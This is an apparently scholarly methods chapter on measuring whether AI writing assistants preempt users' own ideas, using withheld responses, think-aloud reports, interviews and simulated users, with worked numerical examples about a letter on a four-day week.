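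### Controlling what the user sees

The software should generate each response before it starts timing the delay. Otherwise, a response that takes 15 seconds to generate can't appear at 10 seconds, and the actual delay again depends on what the employee is writing. Tan and colleagues held back the model's text until the assigned time, but they still excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than assigned. That rule allows an error of 4 seconds on a 20-second delay but only 0.4 seconds on a 2-second one. It also removes people after randomization, perhaps mostly those with slow connections, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

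Stored responses need to appear on the screen at the usual pace. From March 2026, compar:IA answered repeated questions with either a new response or a stored one, chosen at random. New responses appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored ones filled the screen in a fraction of a second. When Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Visitors also more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. If the argument appeared gradually for the 10-second group and all at once for the 40-second group, the researcher could not tell whether later differences between the groups came from the delay or from the presentation.

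To measure the effect of waiting itself, the researcher can add a fourth group in which the software withholds the response and nothing on the screen suggests that one is coming. If 70% of these employees raise staff cover within 40 seconds, compared with the 60% estimated from the other three groups, the signs of a pending response probably lowered the estimate by 10 percentage points. Employees who are used to the assistant may wait for a response even without these signs, so the fourth group should include some who have never used it. Removing the signs from every group would avoid the effect, but it would also hide from employees that the delay is deliberate, which raises ethical as well as practical questions.

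## Recording thoughts through think-aloud and other reports

If an employee stops typing for 40 seconds, the log of a random-delay study shows only a gap. The employee may be waiting for the assistant or trying to think of a word, or may have thought of the phones and decided not to mention them. To tell these apart, researchers can ask people to report their thoughts. In a think-aloud study, people say their thoughts as they have them, without explaining them. Researchers can also interrupt people to ask what they were just thinking, interview them while replaying their session, or have them write notes as they go.

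Such reports reveal thoughts that users never send. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues had 1,058 people chat with AI models about everyday tasks and privately note why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. One person asked what to prepare for a conference in Brazil. In their private notes, they wrote that they rarely travelled abroad, were afraid of forgetting something important, and found the model's reply too generic. They then asked the model for a checklist without mentioning any of this. Overall, the notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction with a reply, while the messages revealed 450. Logging the text that people type and then delete would also catch some unsent thoughts, but only those that people had typed.

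People also have thoughts whose value they don't notice. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) interrupted people solving puzzles and asked them to write down what they had tried. On one puzzle, a few had written the correct solution without realising it was correct. An employee could likewise think of staff cover, dismiss it as a detail and never type it.

### What people can report

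*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out the standard theory of such reports. In this theory, short-term memory is assumed to hold only a few items at a time, perhaps four, and people can report these items while attending to them or very soon afterwards. They can't report how an item got there. An employee can say "the phones" when the phones come to mind, but can't say how memory produced the thought. People also can't report steps that have become automatic through practice.

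Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much work a person has to do between having a thought and saying it.

At Level 1, the thought is already in words or numbers, and the person only has to say it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might say "seven fives, thirty-five, carry three", then "315", then "765".

At Level 2, the person has to put into words a thought that took another form, such as an image. An employee who pictures an empty reception desk might say "nobody there on Friday".

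At Level 3, the person has to do something extra with the thought, such as explain it, infer where it came from, or check whether it is the kind of thought the researcher asked for. Ericsson and Simon give the example of drivers who had to report every traffic hazard they noticed. An employee told to mention every objection would have to keep checking for objections, and would probably find some they would otherwise have missed.

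The theory predicts that Levels 1 and 2 do not change the course of a person's thinking, although finding words may slow it slightly. Level 3 changes it, because people have to attend to things they would have ignored. Researchers therefore ask participants to think aloud only at Levels 1 and 2.

The best-known objection to verbal reports comes from a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. According to Ericsson and Simon, people who explained their actions afterwards were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced them. If the same applies to writing, an employee's assurance that the assistant made no difference is weak evidence.

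Ericsson and Simon reply that Nisbett and Wilson asked for information that people had never attended to, so people had to infer an answer instead of remembering one. Nisbett and Wilson's objection applies mainly to explanations, such as "I forgot the phones because the assistant distracted me", rather than to reports of thoughts, such as "Who's going to answer the phones?" This reply is convincing for studies that withhold responses at random, because employees need to report only whether they thought of staff cover, and comparing the groups shows whether the response made a difference.

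Even given this reply, some reports are unreliable because people can leave thoughts out or invent them. How much a report proves also depends on the question. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that someone used a particular step to solve a problem, and the same comparison applies to learning that an employee thought about staff cover. The weakest evidence is a "yes" to "Did you think about staff cover?", which an employee could give without remembering anything. It is better if the employee names staff cover when asked whether they thought of any objections, but they can still tell from the question what the researcher hopes to hear. The best evidence is the employee mentioning staff cover without being asked anything.

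Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that reports will be less complete when something interrupts a person's train of thought. An assistant's suggestion that pops up at the cursor is such an interruption, so reports may be least complete just when the assistant would preempt the user's thought.

### Running a think-aloud session

The researcher tells the employee to say whatever goes through their mind while writing the letter, as if they were alone, and adds that they can speak in fragments and don't need to explain anything. The instructions should not mention objections and should be the same whether or not the assistant will respond.

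The employee then practises on something unrelated, such as multiplying 17 by 45 and writing a dinner invitation. *Opening the black box* (Garg, Shelat and colleagues, 2025) recommends a practice session because a typical participant in its experiments found talking aloud only "a little bit" natural. In those experiments the researcher also left the room before the recording began. Leaving the room is especially sensible for the letter, because an employee may not want to voice a weakness in their own proposal while somebody is listening.

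If the employee falls silent for, say, 15 seconds, the software displays "keep talking". "What are you thinking?" would be a worse reminder because it encourages the employee to compose a tidy answer for the person asking, and "Why did you stop?" would prompt them to explain themselves. Because a reminder can interrupt a thought, the software should follow the same reminder rule in every group and log each reminder.

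The recording, the keystrokes and the assistant's responses need time stamps from the same clock. People usually say a thought sooner than they type it, so in a random-delay study a recording can show that an employee thought of the phones before the response appeared, even if they typed the words afterwards.

Finally, at least two coders read the transcripts and mark where each employee first mentions staff cover. The coders should not know whether the employee saw a response, because someone who expects the assistant to suppress objections may read a vague remark about Fridays differently in the two groups. Employees will often reveal that they saw a response by reading a suggestion aloud or complaining about it, so somebody else has to cut those passages first. This also keeps the coders from counting the assistant's words as the employee's own.

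### Whether thinking aloud changes thinking

Most studies of whether thinking aloud changes people's thoughts compare people who think aloud during a task with people who do the same task in silence. Fox, Ericsson and Best combined many such studies in a 2011 meta-analysis. As Garg and colleagues summarise it, thinking aloud made minimal difference when people merely voiced their thoughts, but instructions about what to report affected both how well people did and how long they took. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this pattern, though Ericsson also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Equal performance is also an imperfect test of whether people had the same thoughts, because two employees could write equally good letters even if only one mentions staff cover.

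Schooler and colleagues give the strongest reason for doubt. They studied insight problems, which people tend to solve suddenly after getting stuck. In one well-known example, a man dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the emergency room doctor who sees the boy gasps, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. People who get stuck have to retrieve a fact they know but aren't thinking about.

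In the first two experiments, people worked on six such problems. Two minutes into each, some spent 90 seconds writing down how they had been trying to solve it, while others spent the time on a crossword. In the first experiment, those who described their approach solved 36% of the problems, compared with 46% for those who did the crossword. In the second, the figures were 37% and 48%, and a third group that worked without interruption solved 51%. So describing their approach had hurt people's performance, and the gap was not due to the crossword giving the others a rest.

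These instructions asked about strategies, which makes them closer to Level 3, where Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for harm. The theory less easily explains the other two experiments, in which people only thought aloud as they worked. They solved fewer insight problems than people who worked in silence, but did just as well on other problems. Encouraging them to consider different approaches did not remove the effect. Schooler and colleagues suggest that talking keeps attention on the ideas already in mind and away from less obvious ones that memory might supply. Later studies conflict on whether thinking aloud hinders insight.

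Thinking of staff cover may be routine or difficult, depending on the user. Someone who has organised a rota will readily think about who will answer the phones, but a user who has spent ten minutes listing the benefits of a four-day week has to retrieve an idea that nothing on the page suggests, which is a little like solving an insight problem. Thinking aloud might therefore suppress the objection among the people least likely to raise it.

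Garg and colleagues tested whether thinking aloud changes the thoughts themselves, rather than performance. In their first experiment, 111 students let their minds wander for 15 minutes aloud and 15 minutes in silence, in random order, and answered questions after each session. Three of 21 qualities of their thoughts and experience differed significantly. When speaking, students found the session harder, more often felt that their minds were blank, and reported having more private thoughts. Only one of 18 topics differed. Half the students reported thinking about love, sex or a partner when they had to speak, compared with 64% when they were silent.

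In the second experiment, 102 students did one or the other for 20 minutes. When prompted by the software at random moments to report whether they had just changed topic, both groups said yes 68% of the time. Speaking did not make the session significantly more demanding either, so the extra difficulty in the first experiment may have come from asking some students to speak and keep track of their topics at once.

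The results are encouraging, but the silent students could only report their thoughts from memory, and the study may have missed small differences. Ratings of how often students had new or creative ideas were slightly lower for speaking than for silence (2.43 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). That gap could easily be due to chance, but a real one would matter for a study of objections that never came to mind.

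More importantly, these students had no task. An employee who thinks aloud while writing a letter with an assistant has to compose sentences, speak other sentences, and read the assistant's text. Mind-wandering in a quiet room provides little evidence of how much these activities interfere with one another, so a study of writing with an assistant has to make its own measurement of reactivity.

### Thought probes, replays and written notes

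Some other procedures let people work in silence. With thought probes, people are interrupted at random moments and report what they were thinking just before. Probes are quick to answer, so a researcher can use them with thousands of people, but they miss many thoughts. If probes come once a minute and each covers the previous five seconds, they cover a twelfth of the session, and an employee's brief thought about the phones will probably fall between them.

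Probes can also change what they measure. In the first experiment by Garg and colleagues, some students answered a probe every minute and pressed a key whenever they noticed that they had changed topic. They later reported changing topic much more often than students who did neither (4.09 against 2.74 on a five-point scale). They may have just noticed more of the changes, or the interruptions may have caused more. With the letter, one probe at a random pause is safer than a series, because an employee who is repeatedly asked "What were you just thinking?" will start to prepare answers.

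In a replay interview, people work undisturbed and then watch a recording of their session with a researcher. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society. They had written with an assistant that argued for one side whenever they stopped typing for about two seconds. The replay showed every keystroke and suggestion. The interviewer paused it at events such as a suggestion appearing and asked what the writer had been thinking or planning to write.

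Several writers said suggestions appeared before they had finished a thought. One said, "I was just trying to frame a sentence in my mind". Another stopped to think, saw a sentence appear, and found they were reading instead of thinking. Bhat and colleagues conclude that these writers moved from asking what they thought to asking whether they agreed with the assistant, a shift the researchers call reactive writing. Most of the writers still felt in control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. But rejecting a suggestion doesn't bring back the thought it interrupted, so feeling in control is not evidence that their own ideas survived.

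One writer, who agreed with the assistant that social media is harmful, came close to describing a preempted thought by saying, "I probably would've given a different reason". The writer was guessing rather than recalling an actual thought, and did not identify the other reason. Another writer believed they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Nisbett and Wilson's objection applies to both claims because both are about the assistant's influence.

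Memory limits what a replay can recover. Ericsson and Simon estimate that people need about 8 to 10 seconds to store a new combination of ideas in long-term memory. If a half-formed worry lasts only two seconds before a suggestion appears, the writer may not remember it half an hour later. The replay also shows the suggestion again, so the writer may confuse it with what they had been about to write. An interviewer can reduce this confusion by pausing the replay just before the suggestion appears and asking what the writer planned to write.

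Knowing about the interview in advance can also matter. In the first two experiments by Schooler and colleagues, people who knew they would have to describe their approach solved slightly fewer problems even before describing it, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The writers in *Reactive Writers* also knew they would have to talk about the writing task, because they had booked the interview together with it.

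Bhat and colleagues compared the interviews with logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which included people who wrote without the assistant. They used a language model to sort the suggestions and the writers' text into 20 topics. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. When text accepted from the assistant was excluded, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If 20% of people would otherwise mention a topic, about 50% would mention it after seeing a suggestion, or about 29% if accepted text is excluded.

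The drafts may explain part of this association, because the assistant based its suggestions on them. A writer who was already discussing loneliness was more likely to see a suggestion about loneliness. The comparison with people who wrote alone avoids this problem because the original experiment randomly assigned writers to work with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant covered a narrower range of topics. This fits the writers' accounts of interrupted ideas, but the logs can't show whether they ever thought of the missing topics.

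The logs also show why silence is hard to interpret. In an average session of about 250 seconds, suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that if the people who wrote alone had had an assistant, suggestions would have been visible during their pauses for only 72 seconds. Assisted writers therefore spent about 40 seconds longer in such pauses. The researchers attribute the extra time to evaluating suggestions, which the interviews make plausible.

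Written notes are easier to collect on a large scale. For *ThoughtTrace*, participants chose their own two tasks and spent up to 10 minutes on each, using one of 20 models. They could click a button under each of their messages to add their reasons for sending it, and a button under each reply to add their reactions. The models never received these notes. Participants wrote 10,174 notes in 2,155 conversations, most of them only a few words long.

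Jin and colleagues then tested whether a model could infer the notes from the conversation, which would make collecting them unnecessary. They tried GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and had a language model score each guess from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the person's note. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, where 2 is minimal overlap and 3 is partial. The models did poorly on reactions even though they could usually see what the person wrote next. Newer models may do better, but much of the difficulty is that several reasons fit the same message. Someone who asks for a shorter answer may be in a hurry, bored or reading on a phone.

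The notes may also differ from what people would have thought if they hadn't had to write them. Ericsson and Simon classify giving reasons as Level 3 verbalization. The instructions told participants that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their thoughts, which could encourage them to sound more purposeful than they were. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may adopt clearer intentions or stronger preferences because these are easier to write down. They describe the notes as a record of thoughts as participants reported them, not as they occurred.

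The conversations had a median of 8 turns, compared with 2 in WildChat, an earlier collection without notes. Writing notes may have made people more engaged, but the participants were also paid to spend time on a task. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to randomly assign some people to do the same tasks without writing notes.

### Why reports made with the assistant present are not enough

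Suppose an employee thinks aloud while the assistant responds at every pause. When the assistant gives the argument about recruitment, the employee says, "Yes, good, and two people left this year." This report may be accurate, but it describes what the employee thought after seeing the response. If the response preempted the thought of staff cover, the employee cannot report that thought because it never occurred. Even a thousand such recordings would provide very little evidence of how people would have thought without the assistant, although they would show in great detail how people think with it.

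The notes in *ThoughtTrace* have the same limit. Participants used one button to explain the messages they sent and another to judge the replies they received, but neither was for recording what they had been about to think when a reply arrived.

Recordings sometimes catch the beginning of a thought. An employee might say "so if we're all off on Friday, who" just as the assistant's argument about recruitment appears, and then never return to the question. This is better evidence of preemption than anything in an ordinary log. But the sentence might have ended "who would even notice?", and an employee who would have thought to ask who would answer the phones a minute later leaves no fragment in the recording. To find out how such sentences usually end, researchers have to let some employees finish them without interruption.

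### Combining think-aloud with withheld responses

The remedy is to have people think aloud while the software shows or withholds responses at random. Comparing them with a group that works in silence under the same conditions then gives a measure of reactivity. In the simplest version, the assistant has one argument per letter, about recruitment, which it would offer at the first eligible pause. One random draw decides whether the employee thinks aloud or works in silence, and another decides whether the argument appears. The figures below are invented, and the top row repeats the earlier example.

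| Employees who raise staff cover | Response withheld | Response shown | Effect of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in silence, in the letter | 35% | 20% | −15 points |
| Thinking aloud, in the letter | 38% | 22% | −16 points |
| Thinking aloud, in speech or in the letter | 55% | 30% | −25 points |

The bottom row counts everyone known to have thought of staff cover. The response lowered this share by 25 points but lowered mentions in the letter by only 16. The share of employees who thought of the objection but left it out of the letter was 17% without the response and 8% with it. A researcher who counted only letters would have missed more than a third of the drop in employees known to have thought of the objection.

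The top two rows measure reactivity. Thinking aloud raised mentions in the letter by 2 or 3 points and barely changed the effect of the response. This is reassuring about the letters, but it doesn't show whether thinking aloud changed the thoughts that employees left out, because nobody knows what the silent employees thought and didn't write. If speaking made people think of staff cover more often but not write about it more often, the table would look the same.

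The bottom row should exclude employees who mention staff cover aloud before the pause, because the response can no longer preempt that thought. They should stay in the row above, because some silent employees will also have thought of staff cover by then, and the analyst can't identify and remove those silent employees.

Researchers can also use what employees say before the random draw to test the Effective Altruism Forum essay's prediction that people who were close to reaching the thought on their own lose the most. Suppose that 40 of the 100 employees in each think-aloud group have already mentioned the fifth day but not staff cover.

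| Before the pause | Raise staff cover, response withheld | Raise staff cover, response shown | Effect of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who mentioned the fifth day | 32 (80%) | 12 (30%) | −50 points |
| 60 who did not | 23 (38%) | 18 (30%) | −8 points |

In this example, the first group loses far more from the response than the second, as predicted in the essay. The comparison is fair because employees spoke about the fifth day before the software decided whether to respond. Sorting employees by what they said afterwards would not be fair, since the response could have changed what they said.

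Recordings can also show whether an employee is waiting for the assistant, which keystrokes and the length of a silence cannot. An employee who says "is it going to suggest something?" during a withheld response is waiting, while one who mutters about Fridays is still thinking about the letter. If half the employees with a withheld response talk about the assistant, the researcher knows that the 55% from that group is a poor estimate of what people would think with no assistant. Dropping the employees who mention it would not fix the estimate, because they may also be the ones who were stuck.

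Thinking aloud can change when the assistant responds. People often stop typing while they talk, so if the assistant responds after three seconds without a keystroke, people who think aloud will have more eligible pauses and may get a response earlier in their letters. The researcher should therefore compare when the first eligible pause occurs in the silent and think-aloud groups. If it comes much earlier in the think-aloud group, the software could wait until the employee has stopped both typing and speaking, though the silent group would then get its responses under a different rule.

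Think-aloud sessions take a lot of work to transcribe and code, so these studies tend to be small. With 100 employees in each of the four groups, the estimated drop of 25 points in the bottom row would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The test for reactivity would be much weaker, because the 1-point difference between the effects in the top two rows would have a margin of about 17 points. Thinking aloud could have doubled or removed the effect of the response without the study detecting the change. Silent sessions take little work because the software scores only the letters, but even an unlimited number of them would reduce the 17-point margin only to about 13 points.

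## Asking users afterwards, or simulating them

In all the methods so far, the researcher captures the employee's own answer during the session by asking for it early, holding the assistant back or recording speech. Filling in the answer later is much easier. The researcher can ask employees what they would have written without the assistant, or have a language model predict it from their past writing. Both methods give an answer even for sessions that nobody planned to study. But these answers are guesses, so the researcher should check them against a randomized study before relying on them.

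### Two ways to ask

Surveys often ask people directly whether something changed their minds. In 2017, a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2020) argue that many of these voters supported Moore anyway and used the question to say so, rather than to report a change. When Graham and Coppock let people state their current view first, the share who reported any change fell by 10 percentage points.

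Graham and Coppock call this type of question the change format and propose replacing it with a counterfactual format. People first give their present view. They then imagine that they had never received the information, and answer the same question again. The estimated effect on each person is:

estimated effect = Y(1) − guessed Y(0)

Y(1) is the view the person holds now, and the guessed Y(0) is the view they think they would have held. Subtracting the guess from Y(1) gives the true effect, Y(1) − Y(0), only if the guess is right.

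Graham and Coppock tested the accuracy of the guesses with experiments on ten pieces of information that participants were unlikely to know already. They randomly assigned some participants to read the information before giving their view, and used the difference between those who read it and those who did not as the benchmark for both formats. Analysing Democrats and Republicans separately gave 20 comparisons. The change format got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of them. The counterfactual format got it wrong in 3, and in those 3 neither its estimate nor the experimental one was distinguishable from zero. The counterfactual estimate still differed significantly from the experimental one in 6 of the 20 comparisons.

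One experiment concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment. In the change format, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while most Republicans said it made no difference. But the experiment found that the accusation lowered support among Republicans by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect among Democrats, who presumably had little support to withdraw. The counterfactual format gave drops of 1.07 points for Republicans and 0.49 for Democrats. It correctly showed a larger drop among Republicans, but it understated that drop by about half and overstated the one among Democrats.

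Graham and Coppock warn that the counterfactual format measures what people believe about an effect, which may differ from the effect itself. This matters for writing assistants, because most users in the experiments on biased suggestions did not notice that the assistant had influenced them.

For the letter about the four-day week, "Did the assistant make you leave anything out?" is a change question, and an employee who finds the assistant annoying may say yes just to complain. The counterfactual version is "If the argument about recruitment had not appeared, which points would you have made?" This is harder than the survey questions because the employee has to come up with the missing thought, not just adjust a rating. Someone who still hasn't thought of staff cover will leave it off the list, and the researcher will record no loss. The interviewer could mention staff cover, but many employees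 would then say they would have thought of it anyway.

### Hindsight and mixed-up memories

People who learn something tend to overestimate how much of it they would have known anyway, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had students read short accounts of events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

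Fischhoff's second experiment used almost the same task as the counterfactual format. Another 80 students read the outcome and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to replicate the research, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt repeated this second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized bias. The review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies have found the bias in many settings and that warning people about it makes no discernible difference. Helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might work better, which is another reason for an interviewer to pause the replay just before the suggestion appears.

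A randomized study can measure how much hindsight distorts the answers. Suppose 20% of employees who saw the argument about recruitment raised staff cover, and 50% of the same employees say in the interview that they would have raised it without the argument. The counterfactual estimate is 20 − 50 = −30 points. If 35% of the employees whose assistant stayed silent raised it, the true average effect is about −15 points, so the estimate from the interviews is about twice as large as the true effect.

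After working with an assistant, people may also forget which ideas were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people suggest five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants wrote each idea as a few keywords and later expanded it into a sentence. They had a chatbot for both steps, for only the idea, for only the sentence, or for neither, so that they had it for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each one they recognised, they said whether the idea and the sentence had come from them alone or from working with AI.

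| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With the chatbot | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually remembered the idea as theirs, so they identified its source correctly less often than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Their confidence in these judgments averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right. An employee who gets the point about staff cover from the assistant and writes the sentence alone may well claim a week later that they would have raised it anyway. Participants also made the opposite mistake, crediting their own idea to AI about a third of the time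 when the chatbot had written it up.

A researcher who asks about a single letter on the same afternoon should get better answers than Zindulka and colleagues, who asked about 40 ideas after a week. But their participants only had to remember what had happened, while an employee asked what would have happened without the assistant can make the same memory errors and also guess wrongly.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group whether they would prefer to do simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, alone or with AI, and this group chose AI for 33% of tasks. A second group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. This gap doesn't establish that people can't predict what they would do without AI. The first group stated a preference rather than a forecast, and because the groups contained different people, the study can't show that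 any individual was wrong. The figures also measure only whether people open a chatbot, and someone could predict that perfectly without knowing whether they would have thought of the phones.

In another of the paper's studies, people predicted fairly accurately how long tasks would take them without AI. They expected 99 seconds, and the tasks took 94. With AI they expected 43 seconds, and the tasks took 86. The finding about chatbot use matters most when a researcher wants to know what employees would have done if this assistant had not existed, because some who say they would have written the letter alone would probably have opened another chatbot.

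### Simulating the user

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. The simplest version needs no training. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) uses a prompt that lists the person's past survey answers, followed by new questions and an instruction to answer them as that person. Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on answers from the same person or from similar people.

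For the letter, the researcher could give a model the employee's earlier emails and the draft up to the pause, and have it continue the draft 100 times. If 40 of the continuations mention staff cover, the simulated probability that the employee would have raised it is 40%. The emails should date from before the employee had an assistant, because otherwise the model will reproduce the assistant's habits as if they were the employee's.

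*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that simulation has a major advantage because a researcher can observe the same simulated person with and without a treatment, and that the analysis therefore no longer needs to rely on the potential outcomes framework. This is true of the simulated person, but the real employee's Y(0) is still missing, and the simulation is only as good as its match to real people.

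Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report one of the most favourable tests of simulation in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since revised it using Claude Opus 5.5. Each of 1,052 US adults gave a two-hour interview and completed several surveys. A simulation with access to both matched 72.8% of people's answers to questions it had not seen from the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and family. Giving everyone the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the simulation's accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from the most-common-answer baseline to people's own consistency. In economic games played for real money, the simulation predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did.

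Other simulations have done worse than simple averages. *Synthetic Personalities* cites an accuracy of about 72% for twins built from Twin-2K-500, a set of more than 500 questions that 2,058 Americans answered. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared simulations with simply predicting that each person will give the average answer to each question. The averages were more accurate in all four datasets, including Twin-2K-500. Because most people's answers are close to the average, a simulation can score well even if it captures almost nothing about how one person differs from another. Ahn and colleagues also used repeated answers to estimate how much of a person's particular response to a particular question is stable. The simulations recovered about a tenth of this stable part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

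The records given to the models may partly explain the difference. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in another four. Ahn and colleagues found that simulations captured far more about individuals on questions about the policies they support than on other questions. Simulations seem to do best when the person has already said something relevant. If an employee's old emails complain about the rota, a model might therefore predict the objection about staff cover. It will probably do worse with an employee who would have first thought of the problem while writing this letter.

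Survey answers are also much simpler than letters. For *HumanLM* (2026), 111 people wrote a response to a Reddit post and then rated how closely simulated responses resembled it. Participants noted that the HumanLM model was more likely to match their position and their main reasons. This comparison of content is close to what a study of preempted thoughts needs. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), judges instead read a user's old posts and pick which of two new replies the user wrote. Style can fool judges, and a simulated letter could sound exactly like the employee but leave out the phones. Models have also done poorly at inferring the private thoughts behind people's messages, as the *ThoughtTrace* notes showed.

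### Predicting effects

To measure preemption, a simulation has to predict how much difference a response makes, and it can give realistic answers while predicting this badly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Ji, 2026) simulated an experiment with 59,508 participants from 62 countries. The realism of the simulated answers was only weakly related to the accuracy of the estimated effects, and choosing the models and prompts that gave the most realistic answers could make the estimates less accurate.

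*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested simulations of two vaccination trials. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. Four models fine-tuned on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on a fifth of the trial's own participants, the predicted vaccination rates came close to the real ones. But the predicted effects of the payment, between 1.6 and 2.8 points, mostly reproduced the 1.6-point difference that happened to occur in that fifth.

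Simulated effects can also be much too large. Across five experiments, the best simulations by Park and colleagues produced effects a median of 4.9 times as large as the real ones, although they ranked the experiments fairly well. The number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who planned around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

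A simulated person can change with the treatment. A short description leaves out most facts about a person, and a language model infers the rest from everything in its prompt, including the treatment. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach is technical, and someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. The researcher would then be comparing answers from two different men while believing that the same man tried both coaches.

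Drift can create an effect out of nothing. As in an earlier example, suppose that 25% of employees have organised a rota, and that 80% of them raise staff cover, compared with 20% of everyone else. Suppose also that the argument about recruitment changes nobody's letter. A model that reads the argument might still infer that the writer works in recruitment and has probably never organised a rota. If only 5% of its simulated employees have done so, the shares who raise staff cover are:

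without the argument: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

with the argument: 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

The simulation shows a 12-point drop, all of it because the second group contains different people.

Lin and colleagues detect drift by asking simulated users about things the treatment could not change in a real person, such as their race or citizenship. Statisticians call these negative control outcomes. The size of the drift is half the sum of the differences between the two conditions, which for the rota is (20 + 20) / 2 = 20 points. In small samples, some difference will appear by chance.

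They tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on survey questions that followed a leading statement and on conversations with a chatbot that praised or criticised a book or film. Most of the models showed substantial drift. To reduce it, they had the model supply more facts about each simulated person and kept those facts the same in both conditions. Facts closely related to the topic usually helped, but general ones such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse, and for some models the procedure had little effect. In the letter example, the researcher should at least specify whether each simulated employee has organised a rota. This would remove the whole 12-point error, but a real model would infer many other traits too. The tests compared simulated users only with each other, so less drift does not prove that an estimated effect is right for real people.

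A researcher could avoid drift between conditions by simulating only the missing condition and comparing it with what real employees wrote after seeing the response. But then any error in the simulation becomes part of the estimated effect. If 20% of real employees raise staff cover with the argument on screen, and a model that reproduces the usual objections to a four-day week raises it in 60% of simulated letters, the estimated effect is −40 percentage points.

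### Correcting predictions with a small randomized sample

Even biased predictions can be useful if the researcher also has some real unaided answers. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses a small sample of real answers to correct a large number of predictions.

Suppose 2,200 employees each reach an eligible pause. The software withholds the response from 200 of them at random and shows it to the other 2,000. A model predicts whether each employee would bring up staff cover without the response, using only what they wrote before the pause.

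| | 200 employees, response withheld | 2,000 employees, response shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts they would raise it unaided | 48% | 50% |
| Really raise it unaided | 33% | Unknown |

The predictions are 15 points too high where the researcher can check them. Because the draw was random, they should be about 15 points too high for the other 2,000 as well, so the corrected estimate is 50 − 15 = 35%.

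The correction removes the bias, but it only makes the estimate more precise if the model can tell employees apart. The 33% from the small group alone has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. If the model is right about 150 of those 200 employees, the corrected 35% has a margin of about 7 points, which is slightly worse. Researchers therefore give the predictions a weight, w:

estimate = real share in the small group + w × (average prediction for the large group − average prediction for the small group)

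A weight of 0 leaves out the model, and a weight of 1 gives the 35% above. The best weight in this example is about 0.44, which gives 33 + 0.44 × (50 − 48) = 33.9%, with a margin of about 5.7 points. Without the model, the researcher would have to withhold the response from about 264 employees instead of 200 to get the same precision. If 20% of the employees who saw the response raised staff cover, the response's estimated effect is 20 − 33.9, or about −14 points.

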